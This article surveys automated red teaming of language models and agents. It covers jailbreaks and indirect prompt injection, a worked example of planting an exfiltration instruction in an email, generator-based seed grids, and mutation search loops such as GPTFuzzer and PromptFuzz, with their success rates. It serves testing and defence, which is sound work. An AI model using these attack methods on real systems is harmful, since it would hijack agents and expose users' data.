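# Generating attacks with language models to test AI systems, and the limits on what such tools may write

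## What is tested, and why let a language model write the attacks?

Red teaming, in AI security, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an outsider does. The system may be a bare language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to respond to the text it receives. It may also be an application built around such a model, such as a customer-service chatbot, a coding assistant, or an agent that reads a mailbox and can send messages. Because these systems take input in ordinary language, most attacks on them are also written in ordinary language. Since 2022, researchers and companies have increasingly used a second language model to write the attacks. The system under attack is called the target, and the model that writes the attacks is called the generator.

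### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on a model it trained to attack its other models, describes rewording, fictional role-play and indirection as common methods.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. In a direct injection, the user types the text and tries to override the developer's instructions. For example, a customer might try to make a shop's chatbot reveal a discount code. In an indirect injection, the text is in content the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a hotel review. The user is not the attacker and may never see the text.

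In the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) classify jailbreaks as a type of direct injection, because the end user supplies the malicious text in both. Wallace and colleagues treat the two as separate. Their distinction is more useful for testing because a jailbreak violates a limit on content, whereas a direct injection violates the order of authority between developer and user, and the output it extracts may be harmless in itself.

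Indirect injection is possible because a model receives its instructions and its data as one run of text and does not reliably tell them apart. A test for jailbreaks will not find this weakness. As Shi and colleagues put it, "even a perfectly safe model could still follow injected adversarial instructions", since the instructions can look ordinary. For example, a request to forward an email is normal for an email assistant, and only its origin makes it an attack.

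The right response differs as well. Faced with a jailbreak, a model should refuse its user. An agent that meets a planted instruction and then refuses to do anything has failed its user in another way, because the user asked for something reasonable. It should ignore the planted text and finish the job. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace for testing agents, therefore report three numbers:

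- benign utility: the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks it;
- utility under attack: the share of attacked cases in which it still solves the user's task, with no harmful side effect;
- targeted attack success rate: the share of attacked cases in which it carries out the attacker's task.

An agent that refused every request would score zero on all three measures, which is the best possible score on the last and the worst on the other two. Most of the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of utility under attack. They also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because a weak model that falls for an injection often fails at the attacker's task too. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's lack of ability. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-ran 11 published jailbreak methods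 on 12 models, reports the same effect for jailbreaks: some small models scored as safer than large ones because they could not follow a complicated, multi-step attack.

### One test, from goal to record

For example, a tester might target an email assistant that can read a user's inbox and send mail. The tester puts a meaningless marker, such as BLUE-HERON-42, into a note the assistant can see. The attack goal is the forbidden result that the attack's wording is meant to produce. Here, the goal is for the assistant to send the marker to an outside address that the tester controls. The marker stands in for a real secret, as did the invented passport numbers, social security numbers and password-reset tokens that Shi and colleagues used.

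The generator receives the goal and a description of where its text can go, here the body of one incoming email, and writes a candidate. The tester places that email in the inbox and makes an everyday request, asking the assistant to summarise the latest email. The assistant fetches the email, including the planted text, and then either writes only the summary or also sends the marker out.

The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether the attack succeeded. In this example, a few lines of software search the outgoing mail for the marker and the outside address, and a further check determines whether the user got a proper summary. Debenedetti and colleagues chose software checks because a language model acting as judge may have to read the hostile text itself, and an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. Software can seldom check jailbreaks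 this simply, because harmful help can take countless forms and a person or model has to read the answer.

Last, the tester records the goal, the exact email, the version of the target, everything the target did, and the verdict. The generator can use that record when it writes its next attempt. A person should read at least part of it too. In a small demonstration on a deliberately vulnerable chatbot, NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from a security consultancy, first gives a pass rate of 93.33%. A manual review turned up one successful attack that the judging model had missed, and the rate fell to 86.66%. (The percentages fit a run of only 15 cases, where every error weighs heavily.)

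The usual summary of many such tests is the attack success rate, which has no single definition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides successful attacks by all attempts. In its public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models; 8,648 succeeded, and the rate per model ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Wallace and colleagues instead count the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded. The two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the same target's rate could be reported as 1% or 63%.

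Real attempts are not so independent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) repeated five injection tasks 25 times each, and its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every case had the same 57% chance of success, 25 tries would have raised the average to practically 100%. Some cases must therefore be much harder than others, and an average doesn't show those differences.

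The choice of judge can matter even more than the way of counting. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three openly available models and scored the answers in several ways. Attacks that used languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, which typically looks for stock phrases of refusal. When a language model judged the same type of attack using a scoring guide, the success rate was 2.7%. Presumably most of the answers gave no usable help but also lacked the stock phrases.

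### Where "seed" and "mutation" come from

Much of the vocabulary of generated attacks comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software that Miller and colleagues introduced in 1990. The tester feeds a program random or half-random input and watches for crashes. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, who carried the idea over to jailbreaks, describe the cycle as follows. The tester starts with a pool of inputs, called seeds, picks one, alters it, and runs the program on the result. The alteration is the mutation and its product a mutant. If the mutant crashes the program, or drives it down a path in its code that no earlier input had reached, it joins the pool and may be picked in its turn. In attack generation a seed is likewise a starting attack, written by a person or a model. (It has nothing to do with the random seed, the number that sets a computer's random choices.)

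Crude mutation of inputs works remarkably well for testing programs. A program that opens image files will try to process almost any string of bytes, and one wrong byte in the field that gives the length of the data can make the program read past the end of its memory. Each trial takes almost no computation, and a crash shows that the program failed without anyone having to interpret the output.

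An attack written in prose depends on what it means to the target, and random character changes can destroy that meaning. Yu and colleagues note that the mutation routines of existing fuzzers suit binary or structured data but make natural language ungrammatical or senseless. They instead had a language model alter the attacks through defined changes, called mutation operators, such as rephrasing an attack or merging two.

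Attacks that contain gibberish do sometimes work. One method from Shi and colleagues appends random word fragments to a planted instruction and keeps those that raise the probability of the forbidden action. The finished attack succeeds even though part of it is unreadable. But the search depends on the target's output probabilities, which many testers of a finished product cannot see. Without them, most random changes to prose are wasted.

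### From handwritten lists to generated attacks

People wrote the first attacks by hand, and some collections were large. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's early work. A fixed collection becomes less useful over time because developers train against the attacks they know, and a defence can learn to spot familiar wording without getting better at recognising attacks. Yu and colleagues describe a jailbreak that worked on an early version of ChatGPT but failed on the updated one. After they put extra text in front of it, it worked on both.

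CAISI measured the gap on a larger scale, using an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against it only 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar when a language model rewrote the injections. PIGuard, an injection filter, stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Progent, another defence, also kept the fixed attacks' success rate near zero, but it held up against the rewritten ones too, a difference that a tester with only the fixed attacks would have missed.

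The gap is wider for newer models. *JailMeter* shows that published jailbreak methods become less effective from one model generation to the next, which is partly real progress. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed disguises of a request succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, with roughly 50,000 attempts on each. A search that adapted its attacks to the target's answers succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts.

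People can write effective attacks themselves. They wrote the ones behind CAISI's 81% and every successful attack in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. But attacks go stale, so testers repeatedly need new ones fitted to the current target, and human labour becomes the bottleneck. That competition took three weeks and a prize pool of $40,000. Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but then could not keep up with new versions of the model.

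Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had already used a language model instead of people to write test questions at scale. Their generator was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and their target was the same model set up as a chatbot. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive language, classified the replies. The generator's prompt was just the opening of a list of questions to ask someone. Of the half a million questions it generated, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. In DeepMind's announcement, Perez and colleagues described the method as one component alongside many other techniques.

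The researchers also trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, more than ten times the untrained generator's, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". It had found one line of questioning that worked, roughly what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and kept returning to it. This arguably made its questions a worse survey of the chatbot's weaknesses than the untrained generator's. A milder form of the same training kept the questions about as varied, and as hard for the chatbot, as a set written by paid human adversaries, so the loss of variety was avoidable. But the success rate alone would not have revealed that loss, and every later generator raises the same question of whether a large number of generated attacks makes a good test.

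Perez and colleagues also found that the methods that drew offensive replies most often tended to write offensive questions themselves. The share of offensive questions was 2.3% for the untrained generator, up to 19% after reinforcement learning, and 36% for human-written questions. This mattered little when the tests were about rude chatbots. Testers now also probe for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and for agents that can be made to run untrusted code. An attack text written for such a test can be dangerous before any target reads it, if it contains the hazardous knowledge it is meant to extract or would work equally well on a stranger's mailbox. The harmless marker removes only the first danger. A tool that writes attacks therefore needs limits on what it may write. Its generator must produce attacks without refusing, so the generator's own refusals are a poor way to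 enforce those limits. Some developers use separate software to enforce hard refusal rules, which are bans that no instruction or test purpose can lift.

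## How does a model write the first set of attacks?

The short prompt Perez and colleagues used was enough to test a chatbot for one kind of failure, offensive replies. But an email assistant can fail in many ways and takes in text from several places. A generator given only a general request for attacks is likely to keep writing the best-known kinds. Testers can avoid this by planning the set first and having the generator fill in the plan one part at a time.

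### Describing the application

The plan starts with a description of the application and a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what the attacker can see and change, and what would count as damage. The open-source testing tool Promptfoo has a field for the application description, which its *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls the most important part of the configuration. The sample description in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists a healthcare assistant's features, its users, the records it can access and those it must not, and the format of patient and prescription numbers.

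Such details make an attack believable. A generator without an example of a prescription number can hardly write a convincing request for someone else's prescription. The judge needs the description too, because the same reply may be normal service in one application and a leak in another.

### Goals, entry points and strategies

The tester next lists attack goals, drawing on the application's own rules and on published lists of failures. Microsoft's updated taxonomy of how agents fail (2026) includes the disclosure of an agent's internals, such as the names of its tools or the rules for when it must ask a human for permission. Such a leak is mostly embarrassing in a simple chatbot, but an attacker can use an agent's internals to choose what to target next, so disclosure belongs on the list even if nothing has been stolen yet.

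An entry point is a place where the attacker's text can get in. Some are easy to overlook. For example, many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft's taxonomy lists attacks that put instructions in a tool's description. It also lists attacks in which a malicious MCP server overrides the behaviour of trusted ones.

The tester can also let the generator choose the entry point. In *CART* (2026), the generator receives a risk category and a list of the agent's tools, and picks which untrusted tool will carry the hostile text. This saves the tester work, but the generator may keep picking the same tool. A tester who wants to try every untrusted tool has to name one in each request.

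The last list holds strategies, the ways an attack works on the target. *SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a method from the security company Enkrypt AI, used nine types of prompt, including direct questions, role-play, fictional scenarios and coding tasks. Keeping strategies separate from goals lets a tester combine them in different ways. Promptfoo's *Architecture* page describes the same division between "plugins", which write attacks for a type of vulnerability, and "strategies", which are patterns for delivering them.

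Combining the three lists gives a grid in which each cell has one goal, one entry point and one strategy. For the email assistant, a tester might list 12 goals, such as sending the planted marker outside, deleting a message or accepting a meeting. The 5 entry points might be the user's own messages, the body of an incoming email, an attachment, a calendar invitation and a tool description. The 6 strategies could be a plain instruction, a false claim of authority, a fictional frame, an instruction disguised as part of a document, encoded text, and a request spread over several messages. The grid would then have 12 × 5 × 6 = 360 cells.

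A set of 1,000 seeds averages 2.8 per cell across the 360 cells, but it can still leave many of them empty. If each seed landed in a random cell, a given cell would have a (1 − 1/360)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 6.2%, chance of getting none, and about 22 cells would stay empty. Generators probably spread their attacks less evenly than that. If 80% of the seeds fell at random within one fifth of the cells and the rest fell at random among the other cells, about 144 cells, or 40% of the grid, would be empty. A report that gave only the number of seeds would not show the difference between these two cases.

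Asking for a fixed number of seeds per cell removes this problem, and the tester can first cross out cells that make no sense. For example, if the user is the only one who can spread a request over several messages, 48 cells drop out and 312 remain. But a few seeds test a cell only lightly. If each seed has an independent 10% chance of working, three seeds will all fail 73% of the time. Thirty seeds would all fail only 4% of the time, but using thirty in every remaining cell would take 9,360 seeds. Most testers will have to use more seeds in the cells where a successful attack would do the most damage.

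### Writing and filtering the candidates

The generator now writes candidates for each cell. *SIRAJ* (2025), a method for testing agents, does this in two steps. For each safety category, a model first lists harmful outcomes that the agent's particular tools could produce. It then writes test cases for each outcome one at a time:

tᵢ = G(r, c, U, {t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁})

Here G is the generator, r the outcome, c the safety category, U the agent's tools and t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ the cases G has already written for that outcome. Each new case must lead the agent through different actions or place it in different hostile conditions. (OpenAI researchers split the task similarly in 2024, having one model propose varied goals and then training another to reach them.) For variety, *ASEval* (2026) instead gives every combination of scenario and risk to several different models, which write their seeds independently.

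In *ASEval*, a seed for an agent includes a set of files for the agent to work in and a conversation in which the user asks only for harmless things. The hostile text goes in later. If a file is missing, or the agent never has a reason to open the one containing the attack, the agent can't fail the test, however well the attack is written. *ASEval* therefore selects seeds based on whether they work as tests as well as how well they are written.

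*SafeSearch* (2025) tests agents that search the web. A model invents a realistic query and a harmful result that an unreliable website could cause, then writes guidelines for producing the website and a checklist for the judge. Before the case enters the test set, a baseline agent does a dry run with the manipulated website in place, to confirm that the harmful result is attainable. Without this check, an impossible test would count as a success for the target's defences. However, the check may also throw out attacks that only a more capable agent could carry out.

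Removing duplicates is hard because two attacks can share hardly any words and still use the same idea. One method compares short sequences of words and drops a candidate that overlaps too much with an earlier one, which catches light rewording. Another converts each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups attacks whose embeddings are close. This catches repeated topics but can miss a strategy that recurs across many topics.

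### Human attacks, example harms and written policies

The seeds themselves can come from collected human attacks, from a list of example harms or from a written policy.

Human attacks are useful because real people wrote them, often against a live system. Promptfoo can load several public datasets, including a well-known collection of human-written jailbreaks. An organisation can also supply its own attacks, and Promptfoo's *Intent (Custom Prompts) Plugin* page suggests using past abuse attempts and prompts that customers have reported. These are probably the most valuable human seeds, since they come from people who wanted something from the application being tested. Public collections become outdated, as the previous section described, and some were never very hostile. Kumar and colleagues complain that the human-written datasets they reviewed consist largely of harmful questions asked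 outright, which current models easily recognise and refuse.

The tester can start from example harms, which are specific forbidden results, and have the generator write attacks for each. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, for one such test. A fixed list makes methods easy to compare because every method has the same goals. But it can't contain every harm, somebody has to extend it whenever the rules change, and, like a fixed set of attacks, it becomes less useful once developers train against it.

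A model can help extend the list. Kumar and colleagues took an existing taxonomy with 6 broad categories of harm and 32 subcategories, and had a model divide these into about 300 narrower topics. A second model wrote articles and posts on each topic, and the first model extracted requests from them in the nine prompt types. This produced a synthetic dataset of 51,000 prompts. The articles and posts gave the first model details that the taxonomy lacked, but the method required producing a large amount of harmful material just to write the prompts.

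Their success rate counts a category as broken if at least one of its prompts worked, so a broader category has more chances to be counted as broken. By that rule, GPT-4o scored 100% over the subcategories. Across the models they tested, the reported minimum was more than 27 of 32 subcategories, but only a little over 58 of the 279 narrowest categories, about a fifth.

A written policy describes a class of forbidden replies, and the generator produces the specific cases. If the rules change, the tester edits a paragraph instead of writing hundreds of new examples. Judging becomes harder, because the judge must decide whether a reply breaks a general rule rather than whether it gives one particular piece of help. *AutoRed* (2025) also uses no starting list of harmful instructions. Its free-form method produced test sets of 820 and 6,342 prompts, which the paper describes as more varied in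 meaning than those of earlier automated methods.

### Jailbreak-Zero

Hu and colleagues, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, turned the policy-based approach into a full test. Their policies are the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying unsafe content. The categories range from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and specialised advice. They judge a set of attacks by its success rate and three other measures.

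Coverage is the share of policies, or of policy and language pairs, for which the generator finds enough different successful attacks within a fixed budget:

coverage = (1/PL) Σₚ Σₗ [xₚₗ > N]

P is the number of policies, L the number of languages, and xₚₗ the number of unique successful attacks for policy p in language l. The bracket equals 1 if xₚₗ exceeds the threshold N and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues set N to a tenth of the attacks generated.

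To measure diversity, Hu and colleagues used embeddings to group a sample of up to 1,000 successful attacks per policy by topic, then averaged the number of distinct topics. Fidelity compares the attacks with real users' prompts using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2, on real user prompts, divided its perplexity on those prompts by its perplexity on the generated attacks, and averaged the result over the policies. A score of 1 would mean that the attacks were as predictable as real users' prompts, and a score of 0.5 would mean that their perplexity was roughly twice as high.

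Coverage in *Jailbreak-Zero* requires successful attacks, whereas a cell of the grid counts as filled once a valid attack exists for it, whether or not the attack works. Coverage in *Jailbreak-Zero* therefore goes up with a better generator and also with a weaker target, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The threshold is also high for a safety test. The main experiments used 20,000 attacks per policy, and at that number a policy with 1,900 successes would count as uncovered.

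In the basic method, the generator is given a policy's name and definition but no list of known tricks. The generator is Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, and it writes thousands of attacks in parallel instead of refining one. The target, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, answers each attack five times, and Llama Guard classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. An attack counts as successful only if all five answers are unsafe, which excludes attacks that worked once by luck. Testing 14 policies this way takes 1.4 million replies, which is affordable with a small model on the tester's own machines but expensive with a large commercial one.

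Hu and colleagues then tried to improve the set, first without training. They showed the generator an earlier successful attack and asked for something different to get new topics, and they blended its word choices with those of a model tuned on user prompts to get more natural wording. They also trained the generator on pairs of its own successful and unsuccessful attacks. In one version, they removed near-duplicates from the training data and added pairs that favoured user-like wording.

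| Generator | Policies covered | Average success rate | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, steered towards new topics and natural wording | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 215.5 | 0.480 |
| Trained on success alone | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained on success, variety and natural wording | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

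(The paper gives 85.9% for the coverage in the last row, although 12 of 14 is 85.7%.)

Training on success alone more than doubled the success rate, but the attacks covered fewer topics and were worded less naturally than without training. Perez and colleagues' generator had the same problem more severely. The combined training had a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than training on success alone but covered far more topics, which looks worthwhile for a first set of attacks. However, the diversity score counts only topics, so attacks on all 321 topics could in principle use the same fictional frame.

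The trained generator also did better on policies that were not in its training data, which suggests that it had learned more than a few topics. This benefit shrank with more than 3,000 training examples per policy. Hu and colleagues twice retrained the target to refuse the attacks they had found, and retrained the generator against each new version. The generator's success rate fell only from 48.4% to 39.4%.

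Hu and colleagues' highest success rates come from the older kind of test. On the 200 HarmBench behaviours, the untrained method reached 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. A behaviour counted as broken if any of 30 attacks worked, and those 30 were the best of 1,000 candidates first tried on small open models. Against GPT-5, the method reached 14.0% and 23.0% at the two lowest reasoning settings and 0% at the medium one, where the service rejected most of the inputs before the model responded. Hu and colleagues suspect that a filter outside the model blocked them. Their evidence for using broad and varied seeds is therefore stronger than their evidence that such seeds still break current products.

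### How current tools fit seeds to an application

An attack can fail because it has nothing to do with the application. In *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?*, written for Promptfoo, Sauter gives the example of a hotel chatbot that answers only requests about trips. It may reject all 10,000 entries in a file of standard attacks, but an attack that mentions a trip to Miami and a $500 budget has a better chance of working. Sauter offers no measurements, and Promptfoo sells tailored attacks. But CAISI similarly found that attacks developed for one model worked better than standard ones.

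Promptfoo testers choose plugins for their goals and can add rules in ordinary language. Promptfoo's *Policy Plugin* page gives the example of a shop that must not issue refunds outside the return window unless a manager has approved an exception. The generator writes requests that try to get a refund the rule forbids. A tester can also define several contexts, such as a logged-in customer and an administrator, and the tool writes a separate set of attacks for each. The default is 5 tests per plugin, so 12 goals would give 60 seeds before any strategies transform them. That is reasonable for a first look but far too few for the 360-cell grid. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, and OpenAI's *Red teaming* page directs developers to the tool for generating test cases.

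Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent starts from a curated set of seed prompts for each category of risk, by default 10 prompts in each of four categories. Strategies that alter these seeds produce more attacks. In an example from Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, the agent sends four seeds in their original form and in four altered forms, so the target replies to 20 attacks based on only four underlying requests. Organisations whose rules differ from Microsoft's can supply their own file of seeds.

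Curated seeds work less well for agents, because which actions are forbidden depends on the agent's tools. Microsoft (2025) announced tests for such risks in November. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*, the tool drafts a list of prohibited actions for the agent being tested, and the user reviews and edits it. The tool then writes attacks from the approved list and uses the same list to judge the results. The human review is important because the tool writes no attack for an action missing from the list, and the judge may not flag that action if the agent performs it anyway.

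For indirect injection, the tool pairs harmless user requests with simulated tool outputs that have a slot for the attack. Microsoft acknowledges that the sensitive data is synthetic, that the simulated tools can only retrieve data, and that the tests for prohibited actions and data leaks are in English and last a single turn. Those tests therefore don't cover attacks that need a longer conversation.

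### Where the first set falls short

Generated requests are often stereotyped. Kumar and colleagues criticise an earlier generator, AART, for reusing the same formats and opening many requests with the same words, even though a person had selected the topics. A grid helps only if the generator follows it. A model told to use a false claim of authority may write yet another fictional story instead, so someone should check a sample of seeds against the cells they are supposed to fill.

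Other seeds are varied but irrelevant to the application being tested. Sauter imagines an attack that gets a model to write the first chapter of a ghost story, which would be a misuse of a customer-support chatbot but normal use of a tool for novelists. A general list of harms will contain many goals like this, and successes on them can raise the attack success rate without revealing anything the owner needs to fix. Promptfoo advises testers to remove plugins that don't fit the application.

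Some cells stay empty because the generator refuses to fill them. Kumar and colleagues found that even two models released as "uncensored" refused many of their tasks, and Promptfoo warns that some model providers may disable an account used to generate harmful tests. The missing seeds are unlikely to be a random sample, since a generator will presumably refuse most often where the harm is gravest. If the results list only the attacks that ran, those cells look the same as cells where every attack failed. A tester can prevent this by recording why each cell is empty: the combination was impossible, the generator refused, the filter removed every candidate, or nobody asked for one. Even with a full grid, a pass covers only a finite set of cases, which the *Red teaming* guide for Strands Agents, a toolkit used to build agents, calls "evidence, not a guarantee".

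## How does mutation turn one attack into many?

Testers mutate their seed attacks because a target that resists one wording may still fail against a slightly different one. A mutation tool needs a way to alter a text, and most also have a way to choose which texts to alter further.

The simplest alterations are fixed transforms, which a few lines of code can apply the same way every time. Examples include encoding the text in Base64, which represents any data as plain characters, and inserting invisible characters into a word. These transforms take almost no computation. Having a language model rewrite the attack instead requires a model call, gives a different result each time, and sometimes changes the meaning by accident.

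With both kinds of alteration, the tool can alter every seed, send out the results and count the successes only at the end. In a search, the tool instead uses the target's replies to choose what to alter next. The best-known mutation tools are searches that use a model to rewrite the seeds.

### The GPTFuzzer loop

GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern for several later tools. It starts from 77 jailbreak templates that people wrote. A template sets up a scenario and leaves a slot for the forbidden question, so one template can serve many attack goals. Each round has five steps:

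1. Choose a template from the pool.
2. Have a language model apply one mutation operator to it.
3. Put the attack goal in the slot and send the result to the target.
4. Judge the reply.
5. Add the mutant to the pool if it worked, and discard it otherwise.

The loop ends when it has used up its query budget, the number of messages it may send to the target.

A tester could run the same loop on the email assistant with the planted marker BLUE-HERON-42. Suppose the seed is an email that falsely claims to come from the IT department and asks the assistant to send the marker to an outside address. Five operators vary the seed while keeping the attack goal the same. Generate keeps the seed's style but changes its content, so the notice might now concern a building inspection. Crossover merges the seed with another one, such as an instruction disguised as part of meeting minutes. Expand adds text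 at the start, because the rewriting model often failed when Yu and colleagues told it to insert text further in. Shorten condenses the seed, and rephrase rewords every sentence while keeping the meaning.

Yu and colleagues tested the operators one at a time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. In *LLM-Fuzzer*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead removed one operator at a time. The table gives the share of 100 forbidden questions for which the best single mutant worked, after 50,000 queries.

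| Operator | Only this operator (2023) | All except this operator (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | 37% | 54.4% |
| Crossover | 47% | 52.4% |
| Expand | 39% | 51.4% |
| Shorten | 23% | 55.3% |
| Rephrase | 32% | 55.6% |
| All five together | 60% | 57.8% |

(The columns are not directly comparable. The 2024 experiment used questions on which every human-written template had failed, and its figures are averages of five runs.)

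The operators that change or add content did better on their own than shortening and rephrasing, which keep the idea of the attack the same. No operator was essential, since removing any one of them lowered the result by 2 to 6 percentage points. The result with all five had a standard deviation of 3 points, so the losses from dropping shorten or rephrase may be noise.

Rewriting without feedback seems to achieve little. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the best human template five times without using the target's replies. The rewrites did about as well as human-written templates but much worse than GPTFuzzer's mutants.

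### Choosing the next seed

A tool that always alters its most successful seed may miss a better one that it has hardly tried. A tool that treats all seeds alike wastes most of its queries. GPTFuzzer's selection rules build on a standard formula for this trade-off, which gives each seed a score:

score = r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the seed's average reward, N the number of rounds so far, n the number of times the tool has chosen this seed, and c a constant. When the tool tries each mutant on many goals, the reward is the share of them that the mutant reaches. The first term is larger for seeds that have worked, and the second is larger for seeds with few tries.

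Suppose that after 100 rounds the tool has chosen seed A 40 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and has never chosen seed B. With c = 1, A scores 0.5 + √(9.21/41), or 0.97. B has no reward yet but scores √9.21, or 3.03, so the tool tries B. If B's mutants keep failing, B's score falls with each try and drops just below A's after nine failures. With c = 0.5, the tool would return to A after four failures.

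The tool can still select a seed that succeeds early more than most others, and that seed's descendants then fill the pool. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the attacks in a tree, with each successful mutant below its parent. The tool starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the highest-scoring child until it reaches an attack with no children. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, is best known from game-playing programs.

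The tool changes the search method in two ways. At each step it has a 10% chance of stopping early, which lets it reuse an attack it has already mutated. It also subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every attack on the path, including the root, though a success always earns at least 0.2. A mutant that reaches 60% of the goals earns 0.4 on a path of two and the minimum of 0.2 on a path of five, so long chains of mutations gradually lose their advantage.

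In the 2024 experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best mutant worked on 34% of the questions with random seed selection, 54% with the plain formula, 50% with ordinary tree search, and 58% with the modified tree search. Most of the gain over random selection therefore came from using the target's replies to choose seeds. The modified tree search beat the plain formula by about 4 points, little more than the variation between runs.

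### What the loop found on its original targets

In 2023, Yu and colleagues tried 77 human-written templates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the templates alone worked on 54 of 100 questions. They then ran GPTFuzzer on the other 46, with up to 500 queries for each. It succeeded on 43 when it started from all 77 templates, and on all 46, with an average of 22 queries each, when it started from only the five best.

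The loop still succeeded on 21 of the 46 questions when it started only from templates that had failed on every question. A tester who throws out every template that fails on its first try will therefore lose some that mutation could have made work.

The 2024 version succeeded on about 97 of 100 new questions against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90 against Llama-2-7B-Chat. It averaged 225 and 345 queries respectively, and cost about 5 and 6 US cents per question. Both models are long out of date, as are GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, on which the 2023 mutants also worked. These results show that the search works, but they are weak evidence of how a current model would fare.

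The mutants also often share expressions or structures with the human-written templates, which makes new attack patterns hard to find, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

### PromptFuzz: a rehearsal and early stopping

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) applied the same five operators to direct prompt injection. Its test cases came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions to protect an access code and try to get past other players' instructions. An attack had to either extract the code or make the model print "Access Granted". Both goals are harmless and as easy to check as the planted marker. The target was the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 150 sets of defensive instructions for each goal.

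PromptFuzz begins with a practice phase on 50 other defences. It applies every operator to each of 80 human-written seeds and tries every mutant on every practice defence, which takes 20,000 queries. It then keeps the 50 seeds whose mutants did best and saves up to 20 successful mutants per operator. In the main phase, it uses the more successful operators more often and gives the rewriting model three saved mutants that resemble the current seed.

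PromptFuzz ranks a seed by how well its mutants do, so a weak seed can be kept if its mutants succeed. This seems sensible, because some of the best injections Yu and colleagues found came from original seeds with very low success rates.

The main phase also stops testing poor mutants early. According to the paper's algorithm, the tool drops a mutant when

s + m < ε × D × b

where s is the number of defences the mutant has beaten, m the number still to try, D the total number, b the best success rate of any mutant so far, and ε a constant, set to 0.5. If the best mutant has beaten 60% of the 150 defences, the threshold is 45. A mutant that fails on the first 106 can beat at most 44, so the tool drops it and saves 44 queries.

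The saving is modest, but the tool also keeps the dropped mutant out of the pool, even if it worked a few times. The selection rule favours seeds with few tries, so many mediocre new mutants could otherwise use up the budget. Without early stopping, the best mutant's success rate fell from 75% to 41% for "Access Granted", but only from 65% to 61% for the access code.

Each goal had a budget of 150,000 queries, which cost about $30. The best original seed extracted the code from 21% of the defences. With the same budget, an adapted GPTFuzzer reached 35% and PromptFuzz reached 65%. For the "Access Granted" goal, the rates were 18% for the best seed, 53% for GPTFuzzer and 75% for PromptFuzz.

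However, the 80 seeds together had already beaten 75% of the defences for the first goal and 80% for the second, compared with 93% and 99% for PromptFuzz's mutants together. Much of the benefit of mutation was that one attack could do what had previously taken several seeds. Mutation also found new weaknesses. In a separate test on the 38 access-code defences that no seed had beaten, PromptFuzz beat 68%.

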